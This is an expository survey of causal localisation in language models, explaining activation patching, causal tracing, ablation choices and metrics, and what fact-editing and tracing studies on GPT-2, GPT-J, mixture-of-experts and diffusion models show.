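# Causal localisation of necessary and incidental activations across the layers of language models

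## What it means for a model to depend on an activation

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Causal localisation tries to find out which of these activations a given output depends on. Researchers change an activation while the model is running, let the rest of the computation continue, and measure the effect on the output. If the change ruins the answer, the activation mattered. If the output stays the same, the activation probably didn't matter, but that conclusion needs further evidence. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it.

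### How a transformer computes its output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still the standard one to study in this research, has 12 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

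Every layer contains attention heads, which collect information from other positions in the text, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network), which transforms the information at one position. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, supplied the picture of this computation that most later work relies on. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Heads and MLP blocks read from it and add their results back to it. Write hₗ for the residual stream after layer l, across all positions. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the layer as two updates:

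h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here Attnₗ is the sum of the outputs of the layer's heads, and h′ₗ is the stream halfway through the layer. Because both steps are additions, the stream at any depth equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all earlier components. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one contribution without changing the earlier ones.

An MLP block processes each position separately, so only attention can carry information from one token to another. In GPT-type models, an attention head reads only from its own position and earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, so information never moves backward through the text. Some effects can therefore be ruled out without an experiment. A change at the fifth token cannot alter anything at the first four. After the last layer's attention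 step, a change at an earlier position cannot affect the next token, because no remaining step can carry it to the final position.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a toy example of an attention head and an MLP unit working together to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". The attention head, in the first layer, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A single unit in the next layer's MLP block then responds to the combination and raises the logit for "Prize".

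### Why observing an activation is not enough

Suppose a researcher records the activations at layer 8 while a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and finds that they reveal the city. This doesn't show that any later layer uses that information. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a component writes to the residual stream stays there unless another layer actively deletes it. Something that layer 3 wrote and layer 5 used may therefore still be readable at layer 11, even if no layer after 5 uses it.

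Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, studied BERT, an older language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the activations, could read the relation between the two key words (for example, that elms are trees) at 34 of the 36 locations examined. But the probes could not show which of those 34 locations, if any, the model's judgement depended on.

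An intervention can test whether a model depends on an activation. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) start from the philosopher David Lewis's idea of dependence, in which an effect depends on a cause if it occurs when the cause does and would not have occurred without it. In medicine, researchers cannot check the second condition for an individual, since a patient who took the drug cannot also have gone without it. They can check it in a network because, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, they can run the same model on the same text under any interventions they like and compare the outputs directly.

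Vig and colleagues brought the approach to language models from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The textbook case is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also acts on the disease, so the drug affects the disease both directly and indirectly through the aspirin. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug and an activation to the aspirin. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To find the indirect effect through one component, they kept the nurse prompt, set that component to the value it takes on the man prompt, and measured how much the ratio changed. In a related experiment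 on attention heads in GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them.

In the same year Geiger and colleagues developed much the same operation, which they called an interchange intervention. They took the vector that BERT computed at one location for one input, put it in the same location while BERT processed another input, and checked whether BERT's judgement changed as their hypothesis predicted. After about 7 million swaps at the most promising location, they found four groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted effect. The largest contained 98 of the dataset's 2,678 examples. The evidence that BERT used the information was therefore much narrower than the evidence that the information was present, although they tested only one location in full and their search may have missed larger groups.

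### Clean runs, corrupted runs and patching

Most present-day experiments follow a recipe called activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes a changed prompt, "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome".
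3. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation with the value stored from the clean run.

If the model outputs "Paris" again in the third run, the patched activation carried the information the model needed to tell the two landmarks apart. This kind of patching is called restoring, denoising or causal tracing.

The opposite experiment is to remove an activation. While the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, the researcher overwrites one activation with its value from the Colosseum run, with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and checks whether "Paris" disappears. Researchers call this noising or ablation. In either direction, they usually repeat the experiment at every layer and token position and plot the results as a grid, called a causal map. For GPT-2 small and a ten-token prompt, a map of the residual stream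 has 120 cells, each requiring a separate run. The two directions test different things and can give conflicting results for the same activation, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating them as mirror images.

### Measuring the effect

The probability of the right answer is the obvious measure of dependence, but it responds unevenly to changes in the logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability.

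They prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream, so a component's measured effect is roughly the same whatever the baseline. The logit difference also cancels out any effect that raises both logits equally.

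KL divergence compares the whole output instead of one or two tokens. If P is the model's probability distribution in the clean run and Q is its distribution after an intervention, the divergence is the sum over all tokens x of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two distributions match. If the clean run gives Paris 80% and Rome 20%, and the patched run gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.19 with natural logarithms. It detects changes anywhere in the output, including those unrelated to the question at hand.

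To compare results across prompts, researchers often turn the raw numbers into the fraction of the behaviour that a patch recovers:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and restoring one activation raises the corrupted value to +2.5. The recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. A patch that leaves the logit difference unchanged scores 0, and one that fully restores it to its clean value scores 1.

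The recovery score can be misleading. If a patch merely scrambles the output until Paris and Rome are equally likely, the logit difference is 0 and the recovery is 2/6, or 0.33. A third of the behaviour seems to have returned, although the patch supplied no information about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logit of each answer separately. Barez and colleagues note that the score can also exceed 1 when a patched run overshoots the clean run, or drop below 0 when it falls below the corrupted run. They add that the score can become extremely large in magnitude when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ.

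### Necessary, sufficient, redundant and incidental

An activation is necessary for a behaviour if removing the activation breaks the behaviour. Necessity comes in degrees, and Barez and colleagues score it as the share of performance lost by removing the activation. If accuracy falls from 90% to 18%, the score is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8.

An activation is sufficient if restoring it in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. The restored activation still relies on whatever the corrupted prompt left intact. The "Nobel Peace" example shows that an activation can be necessary without being sufficient. Removing either the attention head's output or the MLP unit's output from a clean run breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary. When the corrupted prompt is random words, only the unit's output is sufficient. Restoring it alone brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output alone does not,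 because the unit also needs "Peace", which is still missing.

An activation is redundant if the model still works without it, but fails when the other activations that do the same job are removed too. If a ceiling light has two bulbs, a person can still read after unscrewing either one, but not after unscrewing both. According to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), tests that remove one thing at a time systematically miss such causes, and redundancy is very common in trained networks. Without redundancy, it would be hard to explain why engineers can often prune a model with little loss of performance.

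An activation is incidental if it has no effect on the behaviour in any combination that researchers have tested, even if it carries readable information. The light on an electric kettle is incidental to boiling. It is on whenever the kettle is heating, but the water still boils if the light fails.

Removing one activation and seeing no change cannot distinguish the last two cases. That requires removing activations jointly, and there are too many combinations to test them all. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form a manageable 10,296 pairs, but about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. A finding that an activation is incidental therefore deserves the least trust, because one good experiment can show that an activation matters, while showing that it never matters would require testing every combination.

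### The four choices behind every verdict

Whether an activation is necessary depends on the conditions, just as a fuse is necessary in a house without a battery backup but may not be in a house with one. A claim that an activation is necessary means little until those conditions are stated.

Which activations count as necessary depends partly on the behaviour measured. In the most studied test case, indirect object identification, the model is given a prompt such as "When Mary and John left, John gave the key to" and should answer "Mary". Components which establish that the next word should be a name raise the logits of both "Mary" and "John". They therefore count if the measure is the probability of "Mary", but not if it is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John".

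The choice of prompts matters just as much, because patching finds only the activations that handle the difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, comparing a prompt about the Colosseum with one about the Louvre finds activations that process the landmark, while comparing it with its own Italian translation finds those that register the language. A pair of prompts about the leaders Angela Merkel and Joe Biden cannot reveal the components that determine that the answer should be a country, however much the model depends on them, because both prompts call for a country. Results also hold only for the kind of prompt tested.

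The result also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Mueller and colleagues stress that replacing it with zeros, averages, random noise or values from another prompt are different operations that uncover different components. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, so writing it in may break the model by pushing it into a state that does not occur in ordinary use. Zhang and Nanda varied only how they corrupted the input, either adding noise to a name or swapping it for another name. The two methods identified different sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small as important.

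Researchers most easily forget that a model's dependence on an activation is conditional on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that part of a removal's effect depends on what other components are doing at the time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether patching a head would still move the logit difference by, say, 0.5 after an earlier head had changed. Patching one place at a time generally cannot answer that, so they changed both heads of one connection in GPT-2 small. In the median run, the later head's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size, which is reassuring for this connection, though they treat the result as exploratory.

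## Restoring activations in a corrupted run

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known restoration experiments, which used causal tracing to study how GPT-2 XL completes factual statements. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and the results from 2022 and 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. But the tracing studies of 2026 still follow the same procedure and compare their maps with the GPT-2 XL map.

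### One prompt, step by step

Meng and colleagues' running example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". The Space Needle is the subject of the statement and Seattle is the object. The procedure follows the three runs of activation patching, but uses noise instead of a second prompt. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, which are the vectors that represent those tokens before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in general. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, so a city is still the natural completion, but "Seattle" becomes unlikely because the model has lost most of the information about which landmark the sentence concerns.

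They then restore the residual stream at one layer and one token position. Two differences in probability summarise the result:

total effect = P(Seattle, clean) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a very similar prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of", in the 28-layer model GPT-J. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.600, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.599, or 65% of the total.

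GPT-J splits this prompt into nine tokens, so a complete map across its 28 layers has 28 × 9 = 252 cells. Four of the tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", make up the subject. At "Space", the sentence could still be about the Space Shuttle. The whole name is first available to the model at "le", because each position in a GPT-type model can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

### The two sites in GPT-2 XL

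Meng and colleagues averaged their results across 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten draws of noise for each. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they report a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual stream state had a strong effect in two regions of the map.

One region lies in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. This was expected, because the model computes its prediction from the final vector at that position, so restoring that vector must restore the whole answer. The new finding was an earlier site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The average effect there peaked at layer 15, where restoring one vector recovered 8.7 points, a little under half of the total.

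A residual-stream vector combines the outputs of every earlier layer, so Meng and colleagues next tested which components had contributed. Restoring the output of one MLP block or one attention layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, with the best window centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Its strongest window was around layer 32, where restoration raised the average probability from 8.47% to 16.5%.

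Restoring the residual stream at a low layer at the subject's position might succeed because the vector already holds the answer, or because later MLPs at that position compute the answer from it. To separate these possibilities, they froze the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values and restored the stream again. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs, which suggests that the MLPs had already added what was needed by then. Freezing attention instead of the MLPs produced no such change.

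From this they proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers receive an encoding of the subject and add facts about it to the residual stream, that these additions accumulate over several layers, and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, and that no particular layer has a special role.

Some prompts did not fit the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive position was "Windows", not the last word of the name. The model's answer that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo did not depend on the word "Electric". In a prompt about a musician, no window of MLPs inside the name was decisive, and the model seemed to base its answer, "piano", on the word "performing". The average pattern still appeared in GPT-J and in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although the peak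 was at different layers and attention in the first few layers mattered more than in GPT-2 XL.

### Choices that change the map

Meng and colleagues tested whether their map depended on the exact form of the noise. In one test they matched the noise to the spread of real embeddings, and in another they also corrupted the token after the subject. The effects shrank somewhat but stayed in the same places. Much weaker noise barely damaged the answer, so there was little to restore.

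Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping in another name, using 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. When they restored five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with swapped names. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped names.

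The two corruptions remove different information, which may explain part of the gap. Noise erases nearly everything about the Eiffel Tower, including the fact that it is a landmark. Swapping in the Colosseum keeps a famous European landmark in the sentence, so the restored activation has to supply only what distinguishes the two. Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text does not produce. They recommend swaps wherever a suitable name exists, but do not dismiss the results obtained with noise. On simple arithmetic in GPT-J, swaps gave a more concentrated map than noise did.

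The results also depend on which token researchers corrupt. In "When Mary and John left, John gave the key to", they missed most of the three attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output when they corrupted the second "John". When they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead, almost every method found all three.

The choice of metric changes how much the last subject token appears to matter relative to the middle ones. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping names, this ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. When they used noise instead, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the middle tokens had more effect than the last one only with noise and logit difference.

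A likely reason is that probability does not change linearly with the logits. Suppose that only two answers compete and that the corrupted run has a logit difference of −4, which gives the right answer a probability of 1.8%. A patch that adds 1 to the logit difference raises the probability to 4.7%, a gain of 2.9 points. A patch that adds 2 raises it to 11.9%, a gain of 10.1 points, so doubling the effect on the logits multiplies the gain in probability by about three and a half.

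Probability also cannot fall below zero, so it can hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that lower the score of "Mary" in the example above. Restoring such a head should make "Mary" less likely, but if the corruption has already reduced its probability to 3%, it can fall by 3 points at most. When the corruption swapped names, Zhang and Nanda detected both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability.

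The width of the window most directly affects how sharp a map looks. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the effect of restoring the same layers together. For windows of three, five and ten layers, joint restoration gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak at layer 15. The difference could be because a restored window keeps corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, or because several layers together perform a computation that none can complete alone.

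Restoring a window of layers also makes the position of the effect less precise. In the ten-layer maps from GPT-2 XL, the cell labelled 17 covers layers 13 to 22. Windows are cut short near the ends of the model, which Hase and colleagues found could create artificial clusters of peaks. With a ten-layer window in GPT-J, the cell for layer 1 covers five layers and the cell for layer 5 covers ten, so layer 5 tends to show the larger effect.

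For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the 2022 choices of corrupting with noise, measuring probability and restoring a wide window of layers all make the early site more pronounced. With other choices, the effect is weaker and spread over more of the subject's tokens. The claim that MLPs contribute at the subject is therefore better supported than any claim about a single layer or token. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first, and widening the window only if the individual effects are small.

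### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues supported their proposed mechanism by changing facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, alters the weights of one MLP block so that the model places the Space Needle in, say, Paris. It treats the block's second weight matrix, W, as a table that turns a key vector into a value vector. The key k* is the activation inside the block at the last subject token, averaged over several contexts. An optimisation procedure finds a value v* that makes the model output "Paris". The new matrix is

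W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C records how keys are distributed in ordinary text, and multiplying by its inverse shifts the change away from directions that are heavily used for other facts. When Meng and colleagues tried the edit at many layers and positions, it worked best at the last subject token and carried over to rephrased prompts best around layer 18. These results matched the causal map, which they took as confirmation.

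It was a match between averages, though. Hase and colleagues asked whether it held fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one with windows of five MLP layers. Many facts peaked well outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target, for instance at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to insert a false object for each fact, at each of nine layers, and scored every edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

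rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to rewrite there, although they should have been if tracing located the right place to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

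Much of the variance behind the 94.7% must come from the last layer, where editing fails, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every other layer. That left tracing little variation to explain. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this measure. Success on paraphrased prompts varied much more, and the layer explained only 27.9% of that variance. The tracing effect explained 0.1% on its own and 2.4 points more when added to the layer. Hase and colleagues also found no useful link between tracing effects and editing success in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, or among the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

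They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In one prompt, the model must complete the statement that the Autonomous University of Madrid "is located in", and the right answer is Spain. Besides inserting a false country, they tried to make the model give the answer it gives under noise, to make "Spain" less likely, and to make it more likely. In these tasks, tracing added at most 1.5 points to the explained variance in editing success. Their last variant, Fact Forcing, adds noise to the subject, as causal tracing does, and edits the weights until the model outputs "Spain" anyway. Here tracing explained somewhat more, at least for fine-tuning, which adjusts weights by further training. When they fine-tuned one layer, including the tracing effect raised the explained variance from 69.7% to 72.4%. With five layers, it rose from 63.4% to 66.6%. With ROME, the gain was only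 0.3 points.

Even in its best case, the tracing map was a poor guide to where to edit. Suppose a company report passes through five offices, and the third adds the sales figure. If the figure is missing when the report leaves the third office, restoring that office's page brings it back, so tracing correctly identifies the office. But someone who wants a false figure in the final version can replace the true one at the fifth office. Similarly, a procedure for editing a network can choose whatever vector has the strongest effect from the place it is given, whether or not the model normally does anything relevant there.

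Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override the contributions of five or ten other layers, including earlier ones. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this seems to conflict with evidence that rearranging a transformer's layers damages it, for which they cite a 2021 analysis of BERT. Meng and colleagues cite the same analysis for the view that layers can be swapped with little harm.

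*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) further weakens the argument from editing. It develops a way to find the best possible edit at a given location, so that a poorly chosen edit would not count against a good location. In one example where editing seemed to give strong evidence for particular locations, optimal edits at random locations were as effective as retraining the whole model for the same behaviour. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the model normally uses the edited location. Meng and colleagues compared many layers and positions, which is better evidence than a single success, but their comparison measures only where edits work well. The evidence for the early site therefore has to come mainly from the tracing.

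### Mixture-of-experts models

By 2026, researchers were tracing facts in models whose layers differ considerably from GPT-2's. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP block in a layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Restoring the whole block's output doesn't show whether one expert was responsible or the combination was.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, restored activations in corrupted runs of two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight per token. Mixtral-8x7B has 32 layers with eight experts each and uses two per token. They added noise to the subject, as in the 2022 work, but restored activations only at the last token of the prompt. They measured the logit difference between the true object and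 a wrong one, such as Virginia and Milan for the location of Virginia State Route 33. For each model, they used 128 facts to select a layer and an expert, then tested the selection on 128 others.

To isolate expert e, they computed its contribution cₑ as the block's output minus the output with that expert suppressed, keeping the router's choice fixed. They then added cₑ(clean) − cₑ(corrupted) to the block's output in the corrupted run. In Qwen3, restoring the whole block at layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.901 on average. Restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.463, or 51.4% as much. Restoring other active experts in the layer raised it much less on average, and a patch taken from a different fact did not help, so the expert was contributing something specific to each fact. However, restoring this expert did not make the true object the model's top prediction in any test case.

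Mixtral gave a different result. Restoring the block at layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.457, but the selected expert contributed only 0.099, less than the average for other active experts. The pair of experts that the router had chosen outperformed random pairs by 0.303, so the effect in Mixtral came from the pair. Restoring only whole blocks would have produced much the same map for both models.

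Lu and colleagues did not restore activations at the subject, so their results provide no evidence about the early site. Layer 44 of 48 fits the late site in GPT-2 XL, but Mixtral's layer 19 lies in a broad band in the middle of the model, and layer 21 did slightly better on the test facts. The two models also differ in training data, tokenizer and much else, so the contrast between them cannot be attributed to the number of experts.

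### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of mask tokens, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats until no masks remain. Every position can attend to every other, including later ones, unlike in a left-to-right model. This removes the obvious reason for an early site at the last subject token, because the first token of "Space Needle" can attend to the second.

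Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, still found both of the sites identified in earlier work. They compared LLaDA with LLaMA-3 and Dream with Qwen2.5, pairing each diffusion model with an autoregressive model of the same size and depth. Dream's training had started from Qwen2.5's weights. They added noise to the subject, placed eight mask tokens after the prompt, and measured the probability of the right answer at the first mask. In all four models, MLPs in the early-to-middle layers had a strong effect at the last subject token, and attention in the upper layers had a strong effect at the answer position.

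The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models. Peaks tend to be higher for facts that a model predicts confidently, so Park and Jo compared facts with similar clean probabilities. The table gives the highest average recovery at the last subject token for three of their nine probability ranges. A recovery of 100% would mean that the probability returned to its clean value.

| Clean probability of the answer | LLaMA-3 | LLaDA (diffusion) | Qwen2.5 | Dream (diffusion) |
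|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The diffusion model scored lower than its partner in every range, so confidence does not explain the difference. Park and Jo conclude that diffusion models spread factual recall over more layers and positions.

Park and Jo also compared tracing effects with editing success. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were almost exactly those where edits worked best, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the two measures diverged after the early-to-middle layers. Neither result overturns the finding of Hase and colleagues, because Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, as Meng and colleagues had. In keeping with the sceptical reading, Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by trying them.

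Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced LLaDA with a corruption better suited to it. They hid the subject behind mask tokens, which the model meets throughout its training, and so avoided noise altogether. With ten-layer windows, they saw two peaks at the subject, at layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25. When they took one layer at a time, the later peak disappeared. No individual MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is full recovery, and the second peak turned out to be many small contributions that the window had added together. (It is separate from the late site of Park and Jo, which lies at the answer position.)

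Only the attention in layer 0 stood out, at about 0.24. Restoring MLPs 1 to 8 together recovered 0.781, and adding layer 0's attention raised this to 0.943. To learn what this attention contributed, Guo and colleagues limited which tokens the subject tokens could attend to in layer 0. Attending only to the words that state the relation, such as "is located in", preserved 84% of the effect, compared with 21% for attending only to other subject tokens. They propose that layer 0 mixes the relation into the subject's position, and the next eight MLPs retrieve the fact from the mixture. This could not happen in GPT-2 XL, because the relation comes after the subject and tokens cannot attend to later ones.

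The finding about layer 0 is stronger than the claim that the MLPs depend on it. The clean outputs of MLPs 1 to 8 reflect what layer 0 supplied during the clean run, so restoring them also restores some of the effect of layer 0's attention. This may be why restoring the MLPs alone recovered so much.

In *TimeROME-DLM*, Yao, Song and colleagues (2026) disagree, reporting that the early MLP site known from ordinary models is absent in LLaDA. They traced the model through eight rounds of unmasking, restoring the subject's clean activations in one layer and one round at a time, and measured the log-probability of the answer in later rounds. The effect was concentrated in the residual stream at layers 8 to 19, in the early-to-middle rounds. Restoring MLP or attention outputs had much smaller effects.

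The difference in how many layers were restored at once probably explains much of this disagreement. Yao and colleagues restored one MLP layer at a time, and restoring single MLP layers had almost no effect in GPT-2 XL either. A peak in the residual stream at layers 8 to 19 is also compatible with MLPs at layers 1 to 8 having written the information into the stream. Their map averages only eight facts, and because they restored all the subject's tokens together, it cannot show whether the last token is special. Their evidence that the round of unmasking matters is new, since Park and Jo, and Guo and colleagues, traced a single pass through the model.

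Researchers have found an effect at the subject in the lower or middle layers of every model where they have looked for one, from GPT-2 XL to the diffusion models, but its exact layers and sharpness vary. The contribution of MLPs is visible mainly when several layers are restored at once. Evidence for the late site is broad but less informative, because restoring activations near the place where a model reads out its answer is almost guaranteed to have some effect.

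### Sufficient in a damaged run

Guo and colleagues showed that restoring layers 0 to 8 in LLaDA is sufficient to recover 93.6% of the probability lost when the subject was masked.

Restoring an activation can recover the correct output even if the intact model does not need that activation. Two redundant MLP layers would both appear as strong cells on the map, although the intact model could lose either one. Two strong cells may also have the same source, because the residual stream carries information from one layer to the next. Restoring it at layer 14 or layer 15 may recover the same fact.

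A cell with a weak effect is just as hard to interpret. Restoring single MLP layers in GPT-2 XL scored close to zero, but restoring ten together recovered about a third of the total effect. Other activations score zero because the noise never altered them. In the prompt "The city where the Space Needle stands is", for example, the noise doesn't alter the activations at "The city where" because they come before the subject.

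Testing whether an activation is necessary requires removing it. To check their tracing results, Park and Jo set windows of ten MLP layers to zero at the last subject token. Removal did the most damage largely in the layers where restoration had helped most, with rank correlations of 0.95 in LLaDA and 0.98 in Dream.

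## Removing activations from an intact run

A transformer can't run with an activation missing. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a researcher who wants to remove one has to replace it with another value. The usual choices are zero, the activation's average over many inputs, and its value on another input.

### Choosing the replacement value

Zero replacement can make a component look necessary even if that component carries no information about the question. For example, suppose an invented model must choose between Paris and Rome. One component writes a number s, which is 4 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum. Another writes c, which is 10 on every prompt. A later unit computes u = max(0, s + c − 10), and the logit difference, Paris minus Rome, is 2u − 4. In clean runs, the difference is +4 for the Eiffel Tower and −4 for the Colosseum. Replacing c with zero changes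 the Eiffel Tower result to −4, so the model answers Rome, although c is the same for both landmarks.

If a researcher sets c to zero, the later unit outputs 0 on both prompts. The logit difference is then −4 for the Eiffel Tower too, and the model answers "Rome". This makes the component that writes c seem necessary, but replacing c with its average over all prompts, which is 10, changes nothing. The zero result correctly shows that the later unit relies on receiving a 10. However, any fixed 10 would do, and the component gives the model no information about the landmark.

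Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts. This average keeps whatever the prompts have in common. If the next word in every prompt should be a name, a component that signals that a name comes next will still do so after ablation. The average can also be a value that the component never takes in practice.

Resample ablation, which borrows the value from another input, avoids that last problem, but the borrowed value carries information about that input. Suppose a component adds 3 to the logit difference on Eiffel Tower prompts and subtracts 3 on Colosseum prompts, while the rest of the model adds 2 on an Eiffel Tower prompt, for a clean total of +5. The component's average over equal numbers of both prompts is 0, so replacing its value with the average leaves +2, and the answer is still "Paris". Using a value from a Colosseum prompt instead gives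 −1, and the answer becomes "Rome". The result also depends on which input supplies the value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup components in GPT-2 small, draws one replacement per head and keeps it fixed across the runs it compares, so that differences between runs cannot come from different draws.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information the model was using. Spoofing adds misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or conflicts with its other activations. In the example above, deletion causes the fall from +5 to +2, and spoofing causes the further fall to −1.

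Their remedy is to choose the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the model's normal output on an input X from the task, M(X, a) is its output when the activation is fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E is the average over inputs. There is no formula for a*, so the method starts from the average activation and adjusts it by gradient descent.

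No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less expected damage than a*. Zero and the dataset average are fixed values, and no fixed value does less damage than a*. If a method draws its replacement at random, its expected damage is the average of the damage that each possible value would do as a fixed replacement, so it can't be less than that of a* either. These methods all discard the activation's information about the particular input, so any damage beyond that of a* must come from spoofing.

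The excess was large. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero for the median component, 17.7% as much as a resampled value, and 33.0% as much as the average. Li and Janson also compared these methods with counterfactual replacement, which takes the value from the same sentence with different names. The optimal constants ranked components in much the same order as counterfactual replacement did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for averages and 0.590 for zeros. Counterfactual replacement needs a suitable counterpart for every prompt, which is hard to construct for many tasks.

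Optimal ablation does not eliminate spoofing, because every available value may convey something to the model. It can also hide a component's real contribution. On a narrow task, the best constant may supply what all the prompts share, so the component that normally supplies it will look unimportant.

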